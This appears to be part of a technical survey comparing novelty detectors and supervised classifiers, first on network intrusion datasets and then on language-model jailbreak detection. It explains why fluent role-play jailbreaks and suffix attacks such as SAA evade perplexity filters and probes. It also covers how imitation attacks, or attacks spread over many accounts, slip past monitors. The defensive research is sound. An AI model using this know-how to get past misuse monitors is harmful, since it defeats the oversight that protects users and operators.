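| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

All four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on. These figures are inflated because Zaro split the flows at random, so near-identical flows from one attack could appear in both the training and test sets. When Zaro retested three of the classifiers with a split by date, their average detection of held-out families fell by three to eight percentage points.

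### Unequal alarm budgets

Xu and Liu did not set their detectors to the same false-positive rate. Their counts of benign flows, 13,261 in the test on unseen attacks, show how far apart the rates were. The last column of the table applies these rates to the million-request service, assuming that all 100 of its daily attacks are of these kinds.

| Detector | Unseen attacks caught | False-positive rate | False alarms per attack caught |
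|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 17.5% | 0.25% | about 140 |
| Convolutional network | 19.5% | 1.9% | about 980 |
| One-class support vector machine | 65.0% | 6.7% | about 1,020 |
| Local outlier factor | 38.0% | 16.3% | about 4,300 |

The *local outlier factor* is a novelty detector that compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. The 83.7% that Xu and Liu report for it is the share of benign flows it did not flag, so the figure does not support their claim that it has high recall on unknown attacks.

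The one-class machine caught over three times as many attacks as the convolutional network, but it also raised 3.5 times as many false alarms. If an operator discarded a random 71% of its alarms, its false-positive rate would fall to the network's 1.9%, and it would catch about 2,470 attacks, slightly fewer than the network's 2,591. Raising the threshold might catch more attacks at that rate than discarding alarms at random, but Xu and Liu's results do not show whether it would, or how many more attacks the neural networks would catch at the one-class machine's false-positive rate of 6.7%.

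Zaro's results allow an estimate of how much a novelty detector gains from a higher false-positive rate. The autoencoder caught 0.6% of distributed denial-of-service flows at a 1% false-positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.959, which means that on average 4.1% of benign flows score higher than an attack flow. If more than 61% of the attack flows had over 6.7% of benign flows above them, that average would exceed 4.1%. The autoencoder would therefore catch at least 39% of these attacks at Xu and Liu's false-positive rate of 6.7%.

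Allowing more false alarms can by itself make a nearly useless novelty detector look respectable. In the million-request service, the extra detection would bring about 57,000 more false alarms a day.

Laskov and colleagues compared both approaches at the same false-positive rates, up to 10%, so a difference in those rates does not explain their result. Each of their 30 test samples had 2,000 connections, of which 5% were attacks, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depended on just 19 benign connections per sample. Averaging over the samples reduces the resulting noise.

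### High AUROC with low detection

Across Zaro's six families, the isolation forest had an average AUROC of 0.88 and the autoencoder 0.90. Both averages are fairly good, but the isolation forest caught less than 1% of the attacks in four of the six families, so flagging flows at random would have worked better.

AUROC can hide such failures because it averages over all thresholds. Zaro attributes the failures to a long tail of odd but harmless flows in benign traffic. A novelty detector limited to a 1% false-positive rate can catch an attack only if it looks stranger than all but the strangest 1% of benign flows. Most attacks in this dataset look stranger than a typical benign flow but don't reach that threshold.

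In the one-feature example, a small share of odd benign flows is enough to defeat the novelty detector, which flags values far from zero. Without them, it has an AUROC of 0.97 and catches 66% of the attack at +3 with a 1% false-positive rate. If 2% of benign values are harmless oddities spread between −10 and −100, the AUROC falls only to 0.95. But the oddities then account for all the false positives allowed at that rate, so the threshold rises to 55 and the detector catches none of the attack.

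A classifier trained on the attack at +3 would still catch about 75% of it, because it has learned to ignore large negative values. Labelled attacks can therefore help even when the benign data are unchanged, by showing which kinds of unusual values can be ignored. The classifier would still miss an attack at −3, but now the novelty detector would too.

AUROC is also a poor way to choose between detectors. On port scans, the isolation forest and the autoencoder had almost the same AUROC, 0.973 and 0.974, but the isolation forest caught 61% of the scans and the autoencoder caught 18%. Among the classifiers, XGBoost had a higher average AUROC than the random forest, 0.966 against 0.963, but caught about half as many unseen attacks. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares autoencoders with a supervised model by removing one attack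 type at a time and averaging the AUROC. This ensures that the attacks are unseen, but the average doesn't show how many of them either detector would catch.

A high weighted F1 score can hide a failure to detect attacks. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), tree-based classifiers caught none of 159 unseen botnet and infiltration flows at their normal threshold, yet their weighted F1 stayed above 0.97. The score combines precision and recall for both classes, weighted by class size, and 99.9% of the test flows were benign. One of the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.755, so it might have caught some of the attacks at a lower threshold.

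### Forty-seven algorithms on eleven datasets

The broadest comparison seems to favour detectors that use no labels. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, tested 47 algorithms on 11 intrusion datasets. For each dataset they made several training sets, each missing one attack category, which gave 58 variants in all. The table shows averages for a few algorithms, with accuracy measured on all the test data, both benign and attack.

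| Algorithm | Uses labels | Unknown attacks caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Yes | 38% | 94.8% |
| Random forest | Yes | 35% | 94.5% |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 54% | 87.1% |
| Isolation forest | No | 55% | 87.6% |
| FastABOD | No | 64% | 85.3% |
| Boosted FastABOD | No | 65% | 90.8% |

FastABOD measures the angles between the lines from an input to pairs of its neighbours. From a point far outside the data, all the neighbours lie in roughly the same direction, so the angles vary little. Boosting combines 10 to 50 copies of the detector, each trained on a differently weighted sample. Boosting raised FastABOD's accuracy by more than five percentage points but its detection of unknown attacks by only one.

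Zoppi and colleagues did not fix the false-positive rate, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with Zaro's, where the random forest caught 76% of unseen attacks and the isolation forest 10.5%. They chose each algorithm's settings to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predictions and true labels. Attacks made up between 3.3% and 79.7% of the datasets, and when attacks are that common, an algorithm can score well while raising far more false alarms than an operator could handle. The algorithms trained without labels also made more errors overall, which Zoppi and colleagues attribute partly to false alarms.

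The unlabelled algorithms also did not train on clean benign data. Each training variant removed one attack category but kept the others, so these algorithms learned from a mixture of benign traffic and attacks, without labels. In the setting with 79.7% attacks, much of what they learned to treat as normal could have been other attacks. Training on clean data might have improved them. However, their settings were tuned using labelled attacks, which an operator who had none could not have done.

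Zoppi and colleagues conclude that boosted FastABOD is likely to be more accurate overall than XGBoost once unknown attacks exceed 10% of the test set. In the million-request service, all attacks make up only 0.01% of traffic, so the 10% threshold is of little use to its operator. The study is stronger evidence that unsupervised algorithms can rank many unfamiliar attacks as suspicious than that they can do so while raising few alarms.

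It also leaves the choice of algorithm open. When the researchers picked the best algorithm that trains without labels for each of 69 training sets, FastABOD was the best choice for 26. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared 17 such algorithms in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape*. They found isolation forests, one-class support vector machines and self-organising maps (a type of neural network) among the most effective, and botnets, worms and fuzzing (bombarding a program with malformed inputs) especially hard to detect. Zaro's results also show low botnet figures for novelty detectors.

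### Errors and other differences in the data

Xu and Liu used the original release of CICIDS2017, which has serious errors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced one to the program that turns packets into flows. Each side of a TCP connection sends a closing packet, but the program ended the flow at the first one. It then recorded the few leftover packets as a separate flow with the same label. Such fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset, and about half of some attack categories.

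A fragment with two closing packets looks much the same whether it came from an attack or from ordinary web browsing. If half of a held-out attack family consists of such fragments, no detector can catch much more than half of the family without flagging many benign fragments.

The labels also have problems. The dataset's creators labelled flows by address and time, without checking their contents. Many Bot flows are failed or empty connections, and some denial-of-service flows are attempts to reach a server that was already down. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these as attempted attacks, while Zaro counted them as benign. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues found duplicated and miscalculated features in *Network Intrusion Detection*'s analysis of the dataset, and *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further faults in the labels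 and the packet capture.

Zaro used the corrected release and removed duplicates, which left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 158,930 in the original release. Bot flows fell from 1,966 to 736 and web attacks from 2,180 to 104. A result that counts every original flow equally can therefore depend heavily on repeated or meaningless flows.

It is less clear which approach the errors favour. Fragments in the held-out family lower detection for both. Fragments with attack labels in the training set probably hurt only the classifier, since the novelty detector trains on benign flows. That could explain part of the gap Xu and Liu found. But neural classifiers also missed most unseen families in Zaro's cleaned data, so errors are not the main reason for their weakness. To measure the effect, a study would need to run the same detectors on the original and cleaned data with the same held-out families,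 and none of the studies here does.

In the KDD Cup comparison, Laskov and colleagues took the whole test sample for unknown attacks from the 1999 evaluation. The benign connections may therefore have changed along with the attacks, which would further disadvantage a classifier trained on the 1998 data. The unsupervised methods apparently had no separate training stage and scored each sample using only the data in it, attacks included, so they would have adapted to the change. This makes the study a weak test of detectors trained only on benign data.

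Laskov and colleagues also balanced the attack types, because floods of one-packet attacks would otherwise dominate the KDD Cup data. Some of their "unknown" attacks were closely related to attacks in the training data. For example, the scanning tool saint is derived from satan, which the classifiers had been trained on.

### The choice of families and classifiers

Xu and Liu's result depends on which attacks they held out. The one-class machine caught 8,623 attacks, about 5,200 of which were Slowhttptest. It caught 95% of the Slowhttptest attacks, 57% of slowloris and 4% of Bot.

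Because this detector never trained on attacks, its results on all the other types are also results on unseen attacks. At a false-positive rate of nearly 7%, it caught 69% of one denial-of-service attack, Hulk, but only about 1% of port scans and FTP password guessing, and 0.1% of SSH password guessing. If Xu and Liu had held out port scans and password guessing, their best novelty detector would have done worse than chance, because it flagged those attacks less often than it flagged benign traffic.

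A classifier's result on a held-out attack family depends on which similar attacks remain in the training set. Every classifier in Zaro's test caught all the distributed denial-of-service flows, probably because the training set still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. But the neural networks caught about 4% of ordinary denial-of-service flows when the training set included distributed attacks but not ordinary ones.

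Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues provide the sharpest contrast in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which uses another corrected version of CICIDS2017. They held out SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form, and Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. The training set still contained two other web attacks, but nothing similar to Heartbleed. The table shows each detector's AUROC and its false-positive rate when it catches 95% of each attack.

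| Detector | Heartbleed AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | SQL injection AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural classifier | 0.072 | 99.4% | 0.996 | 0.6% |
| Isolation forest | 0.955 | 11.0% | 0.722 | 65.8% |
| Autoencoder | 0.995 | 2.3% | 0.686 | 34.7% |
| Autoencoder with compact benign codes | 0.9998 | 0.08% | 0.778 | 34.4% |
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.7% | 0.998 | 0.3% |

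On Heartbleed, the classifier ranked almost every attack as more normal than almost every benign flow, as it did with the attack at −3 in the one-feature example. One novelty detector caught 95% of Heartbleed with fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 benign flows. This is good evidence that novelty detection can beat a classifier when few false alarms are allowed, although the dataset has only about a dozen Heartbleed flows. On SQL injection, the classifier did better, and the same novelty detector needed a false-positive rate of 34%.

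The plain autoencoder has no general advantage over the classifier, even though its average AUROC across the two attacks is higher (0.84 versus 0.53). With a different second attack, the average could have favoured the classifier.

CLAD, in the last row, is the method Wilkie and colleagues propose. A neural network places each flow on the surface of a sphere. Training pulls benign flows together and pushes known attacks towards the opposite side, without grouping the attacks together. The score is the angle between a new flow and the centre of the benign group, so a flow can look suspicious without resembling a known attack. CLAD works well on both held-out attacks, but with so few examples it needs testing on more families.

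The type of classifier matters about as much as whether the detector uses labels. In Zaro's comparison, the random forest caught three-quarters of unseen attacks, while the two neural networks caught about a quarter. Xu and Liu tested only neural networks as classifiers, so they may have compared novelty detectors with the weaker kind of classifier for this task. Zaro's comparison is also limited, because it includes only two novelty detectors, each in one configuration.

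In Zaro's results, port scans are the one large family where novelty detection clearly helps. The isolation forest caught 61% of them, compared with 10% for XGBoost and less than 7% for the two neural networks. The autoencoder also beat those three classifiers. But XGBoost missed nearly all the password guessing and web attacks, and neither novelty detector caught any of them, so a novelty detector won't necessarily find the attacks that a classifier misses.

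Zaro also tried a version of the tree classifiers that learned each attack family separately and flagged flows it could not confidently call benign. This raised XGBoost's average from 40% to 53%, almost entirely by improving botnet detection, but lowered the random forest's from 76% to 67%.

The results also depend on the averaging method. Zaro's main figures weight each attack family equally. Weighting families by their number of test flows instead raises XGBoost's result from 40% to 70%, because XGBoost catches nearly all the common denial-of-service attacks. The novelty detectors stay at about 10% and 5%.

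On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest caught 83% of unseen attacks on average, XGBoost 71% and the convolutional network 28.5%. Port scans were again hard for all three, with detection rates of 45%, 18% and 11%. Zaro did not run the novelty detectors on this dataset, so it is unknown whether the isolation forest would again do better on port scans.

### Variation between seeds

The detection rates averaged in Zaro's table varied widely between seeds. The transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest detected 48% of port scans on average, but its rate was 81% to 85% with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three.

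On port scans, the isolation forest's average of 61% is therefore higher than the random forest's result in three of the five runs and lower in the other two. An operator could not tell in advance which kind of random forest they had, because all five caught nearly every known attack.

The results for the small attack families are even less certain. Each seed had only 32 web-attack flows for testing, so a single flow changed the detection rate by about three percentage points. The random forest's average detection rate was 59%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to more than 100%. Zaro draws no conclusions about web attacks or botnets individually.

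Xu and Liu used one seed for each detector, so their detection rates measure how well one trained model of each kind performs. The rates look precise because the test has thousands of attack flows, but they give little indication of how a model trained on a different sample of the same traffic would perform.

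## Comparing the two on language-model jailbreaks

The network studies disagree partly because they allowed different numbers of false positives. For jailbreaks, Tehabsim and colleagues avoid this problem by holding every detector to the same false-positive limit, either 1% or 5%. They also report results separately for each attack family. They ran five detectors on four open chatbots (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with seven or eight billion parameters.

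### Five detectors that never trained on a jailbreak

None of the detectors was trained on any of the twelve jailbreak families in the test, so each family can represent an unknown attack. Three of them do use examples of undisguised harmful requests.

- The *linear probe* is a supervised classifier. It uses logistic regression on activations from one layer of the chatbot, and trained on 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts.
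- *GradSafe* works out how the chatbot's parameters would change in response to a prompt, and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- *HiddenDetect* measures how far a prompt's activations point in the direction associated with refusing.
- *MTK* runs an isolation forest on the path that a prompt takes through the chatbot's layers.
- The *perplexity filter* is the only one of the five that uses no information about harmful requests or refusals.

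*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a hybrid of the two approaches. MTK compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it sorts the references by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest references are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If four harmful references are closer than all ten, the ranks are 5 to 14 and the average is 9.5. An isolation forest, trained only on benign prompts, learns how this average normally changes from layer to layer and flags unusual sequences. MTK still depends on harmful data, because the harmful references affect every average the forest receives.

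### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

The table shows the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 36.3 | 41.6 | 28.6 | 18.8 |
| GradSafe | 22.0 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 21.3 |
| MTK | 12.5 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 36.9 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 26.8 |
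| Perplexity filter | 17.1 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 8.5 |

The supervised probe did best on three of the four chatbots. MTK led on Vicuna partly because its threshold was looser, since it flagged 2.0% of the benign test prompts and the probe flagged 1.2%. These rates are rough because each test used 500 benign prompts, so 1% is only five prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the chatbots, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

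Even at the best detection rate, the million-request service would catch about 42 of its 100 daily attacks. Allowing a 5% false-positive rate raises the probe's average on Llama-2 to 70.5% and MTK's to 57.0%, but produces five times as many false alarms.

AUROC is a poor guide to how many attacks a detector catches at the 1% setting. MTK's average AUROC on Llama-3 was 0.962, the highest in the study, yet it caught only 17.4% of attacks at that setting. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter caught more attacks than MTK at the same setting, even though its AUROC was 0.574, hardly better than guessing, and MTK's was 0.935.

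### The family that only perplexity caught

One family of attacks, called SAA, largely explains the perplexity filter's odd result. These attacks add unnatural-looking text to the end of a request. At the 1% setting, the filter caught all of them on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, but only 25% on Vicuna. The probe caught none on any of the four chatbots.

Without SAA, the filter's average on Llama-2 falls from 17.1% to 9.6%, and the probe's rises from 36.3% to 39.6%. The filter detects every SAA attack, while the probe detects none, but the filter is nearly useless on most other families.

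An operator who ran both the probe and the filter on Llama-2 would catch between 45% and 53% of attacks on average, depending on how much their catches overlap, and would flag at most 1.8% of benign prompts. The probe alone, with its threshold loosened until it flagged 1.8%, would probably catch about 44%, by linear interpolation between its results at the two settings. The filter therefore adds little to the average, but it is worth having for SAA, of which the probe caught only 0.2% even at the 5% setting.

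The original SAA data contain 500 variations on a single harmful request, which is weak evidence, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 different requests. At the 5% setting, MTK caught 11% of them on Llama-2 and less than 1% on Llama-3. When the researchers removed the unnatural text that perplexity filters use to detect these attacks, MTK caught 94% on Llama-2 and 97% on Llama-3.

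### Why fluent attacks escape

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt's wording is, regardless of what the prompt requests. Jailbreaks that use persuasion or role-play can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, so their perplexity falls within the range of benign prompts and is often lower than that of benign prompts with typing errors or pasted code. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because it flags those benign prompts first. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds, and the filter raised no alarms at any of them.

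*Broken-Token* (2025) describes a version of the filter that scores prompts in chunks to catch short stretches of strange text in long prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues used such a version. In the earlier example of 20 strange tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, a 40-token chunk containing all 20 would have a perplexity of about 665, compared with 21.5 for the whole prompt. As with single-token scores, the operator must set the threshold from the highest-scoring chunk in each benign prompt.

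### Thresholds set on curated prompts

All these results depend on calibrating the detectors on real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also tried a more convenient method, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. The table shows the percentage of benign prompts that each detector then flagged in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts.

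| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most figures are well above that. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

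MTK and the probe make these errors partly because their benign examples include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore look especially normal, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This can't explain the perplexity filter's errors, since it has no such examples. Real users evidently write stranger prompts than the people who compile instruction collections.

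The error also makes detection look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of one type of suffix attack on Llama-2 at a 5% false-positive rate, with the threshold set on Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues also used Dolly and got nearly the same result, 92.9%. When they set the threshold on ToxicChat instead, the same detector caught 42.9% of the same attacks (18 of 42).

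*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports the same problem. A probe with a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the benign prompts in a jailbreak benchmark.

### Calibrating on real traffic

An operator with access to its own logs can avoid most of this error:

1. Draw a random sample of recent prompts, remove duplicates, and exclude anything in the detector's training or reference data.
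2. Remove known attacks. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, one overlooked attack hardly matters at a 1% target, but it could determine the threshold at 0.01%.
3. Score the sample with the detector exactly as it will run, and set the threshold at the chosen percentile.
4. Measure the false-positive rate on a separate sample, preferably from a later date, and check by hand that the flagged prompts are benign.
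5. Measure detection of each attack family at that threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues similarly calibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested on 500 others. MTK's false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target. Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat also worked better on the other dataset than thresholds set on Dolly did, although not perfectly. For an operator with no logs yet, public collections of real prompts are therefore a better starting point than curated instructions, until it can use its own traffic.

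On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and every SAA attack at one that flagged 7.6%. The attacks' scores are so close together that a slight change in the threshold can make MTK catch or miss nearly all of them. Moving to the second threshold would add about 22,000 false alarms a day for the million-request service.

### How reference prompts move detection between families

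If MTK misses SAA, an obvious remedy is to add similar attacks to its references. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA, retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold to 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over three sets of references.

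| Chatbot | SAA, control | SAA, with similar references | Other families, control | Other families, with SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 35.7 | 32.4 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 0.9 | 100 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

The remedy worked on three chatbots, though detection of other families fell moderately on two of them. It failed on Mistral, where it did not improve detection of SAA and reduced detection of the other families by more than three-quarters.

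MTK's ranks suggest why. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, the original SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than benign prompts did, so they looked more normal than the benign prompts. Adding similar prompts to the references gives these attacks more harmful neighbours and raises their ranks. On Mistral, SAA prompts already had more harmful neighbours than benign prompts did. Adding references also changes the ranks of benign prompts and every other attack, so the threshold has to be adjusted too.

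When the researchers redrew Mistral's references at random and kept the test prompts and the forest's random settings fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. An operator should therefore test several sets of references and retest every family after changing them, including those the change was not meant to affect.

### Withholding types of jailbreak

A classifier trained on real jailbreaks can do much better on unseen types than the probe did. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They withheld one type of jailbreak at a time from training, as in the network tests. Among the withheld types, BERT caught 96% of attacks that ask the chatbot to play a character, between 96% and 100% of three types that claim special privileges, and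 92% of appeals to ethics. It caught 98% of attacks of types it had seen.

These withheld types were not very new. The three privilege types resemble each other, so withholding one still left two similar types in training. Detection was lowest for appeals to ethics, which did not closely resemble any other type. Most of the type labels also came from another classifier, which was right a little over 80% of the time, so some prompts of a withheld type probably stayed in the training set. The collection leaves out random-looking strings and languages other than English, which include some of the families on which Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors did worst.

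Hawkins and colleagues did not fix a false-positive rate. Their accuracies of 99% or more imply a rate of roughly 1% or less if the test sets kept the collection's ratio of about nine benign prompts per jailbreak. But real traffic might produce many more false alarms, as it did for the detectors calibrated on Dolly.

Results are less encouraging for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier was right on 100% of a random test split but only 75.5% of a test set made up mostly of three attack types withheld from training. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, so the classifier could score well by recognising shared wording.

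Classifiers can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets, many of them entirely benign or entirely malicious, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A second classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn, the probe's AUROC on one Llama model fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

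The effect on false alarms was larger. The probe flagged 0.8% of harmless emails when its training data included other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when that collection was withheld. A supervised classifier can therefore raise false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs, which is the usual fault of novelty detectors. Withholding whole datasets tests for these false alarms as well as for missed attacks, if the researcher keeps the threshold fixed.

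### Training on benign prompts alone

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for novelty detection. Its detector, T3, was trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. T3 embeds each prompt with three models, measures the prompt's position relative to the nearest safe prompts, and passes those measurements to a one-class support vector machine. The table compares T3 with PolyGuard, a supervised safety classifier, by the percentage of safe prompts each would flag to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

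| Harmful test set | T3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0 | 53.2 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4 | 72.0 |
| HarmBench | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6 | 72.7 |

T3's lead is large on offensive language, smaller on HarmBench and gone on BeaverTails. A version of the classifier Llama Guard also beat it on HarmBench, at 36%. All the rates below the first row are too high for the million-request service, where 45.4% means more than 450,000 false alarms a day. Ganguly and colleagues do not report how many attacks T3 catches at a 1% false-positive rate.

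The test also favours T3 because the safe prompts came from the same collections as its training data and the harmful ones came from elsewhere. T3 could do well just by detecting that an offensive social-media post is not a typical chatbot instruction, in which case it might also flag a friendly post. Its steady results in more than a dozen languages have the same weakness, because it was trained on safe English text and the test did not include harmless prompts in each language.

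Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did check harmless text in an unfamiliar language. They trained a classifier on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, none of them jailbreaks, and then added novelty scores to its output. The scores were perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the average for safe conversations, adjusted for the normal variation among safe activations. Each combination flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

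With the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the classifier alone caught 46% of jailbreaks. Adding perplexity raised this to 61%, adding the distance instead raised it to 65%, and adding both raised it to 70%. But the gain is not reliable. With the 27-billion-parameter version, adding both scores raised detection only from 49.5% to 51.6%.

The researchers then translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, the version with perplexity flagged 11%, and the version with the distance flagged 98%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance score's training data cut the 98% to 7.6% without reducing average detection of unsafe conversations. If 1% of the million daily requests were in Swahili, false alarms on them would fall from about 9,800 a day to about 760. Adding benign examples can therefore quickly reduce a novelty detector's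 false alarms, once the operator knows which harmless inputs it is flagging.

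## When attackers make their attacks look benign

The attackers in these comparisons targeted a network or a chatbot and mostly did not account for the detector. An attacker who expects a detector can also build an *imitation attack*, designed to look benign to that detector. No detector can distinguish a perfect imitation from benign data, but most imitations are imperfect, and a short formula relates the size of the imperfection to the share of attacks that any detector can catch.

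### A limit on every detector

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. V is the total variation distance between the distributions of attacks and benign data.

Any detector flags some set of inputs. The share of benign data in that set is the false-positive rate F, and the share of attacks in it is the detection rate D. The two shares can't differ by more than V, so

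D ≤ F + V

If V is 0.05 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of the attacks. In the million-request service, a detector would catch at most six attacks a day and raise 9,999 false alarms.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the operator chose the set, so the limit applies equally to novelty detectors and supervised classifiers. Even a classifier trained on unlimited labelled examples of this attack can't exceed it. Flagging inputs at random doesn't help either, because a randomised detector is an average of detectors that each flag a fixed set. The same distance V limits the AUROC to 0.5 + V − V²/2, or 0.549 here.

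Many detectors won't reach the limit. If V is 0.05 and one region contains 6% of attacks and 1% of benign requests, flagging that region reaches the limit by catching 6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. In the one-feature example, an attack that shifts the mean from 0 to 0.125 has the same V, but the best detector catches only 1.4% of attacks at that false-positive rate.

An attack can also evade a detector when its distribution is far from that of benign data. The attack concentrated at 0 consists entirely of ordinary values, and both detectors in that example missed it. Yet its V is 0.97, because benign values almost never fall so close to 0. Choosing inputs that each look normal is much easier than matching the whole benign distribution.

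A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack is undetectable. In Zaro's tests on held-out families, the novelty detectors missed nearly all the distributed denial-of-service flows, but the classifiers caught them all at a 1% false-positive rate. V must therefore have been about 0.99 or more for those flows.

V also depends on what the operator records. Dropping a feature lowers V or leaves it unchanged, while recording a new one may raise it. Changing units doesn't affect V, but it can change which inputs have low density.

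### Evidence from many events

An attack that is almost invisible in one request may become visible over hundreds. *Pinsker's inequality* limits how fast this can happen. If K is the KL divergence of the attack distribution from the benign one, measured with natural logarithms, then

V ≤ √(K/2)

The divergences of independent events add up, so n events have a total divergence of nK, and V is at most √(nK/2). If K is 0.005 per event, V is at most 0.05 for one event and 0.5 for 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, the upper limit on the detection rate therefore rises from 6% to 51%.

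Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit on detection, which may build up more slowly. In the one-feature example, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of exactly 0.005. The best detector sums the values of all the events, and the table shows its performance.

| Events judged together | Pinsker's limit on V | Actual V | Best detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.3% |
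| 100 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 900 | 1 | 0.87 | 75% |

By 900 events, the attack is as easy to detect as a single request at +3. The false-positive rate now applies to groups of events, so a 1% rate means one false alarm per 100 groups.

This also limits an attacker who tries to hide by doing a little at a time. To stay as hard to detect over 100 times as many events, the attacker must make each shift a tenth as large, so the total shift grows only tenfold.

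However, the calculation assumes that the operator can tell which events belong together. If the operator groups the 900 attack events with 8,100 benign ones, the detection rate falls from 75% to about 8%. An attack spread over several accounts causes the opposite problem, because each account holds only part of the evidence.

The calculation also assumes that benign customers all behave alike. If their averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same size as the attack's shift, the detection rate cannot exceed about 9% at a 1% false-positive rate, however many events the operator collects. The attacker looks like a customer with slightly unusual habits. Comparing customers with their own past behaviour can remove some of this variation, if the operator has enough clean history.

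Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors business use of Claude, combines evidence across interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Automated systems instead examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that someone with a stolen key can send requests that each look ordinary on their own.

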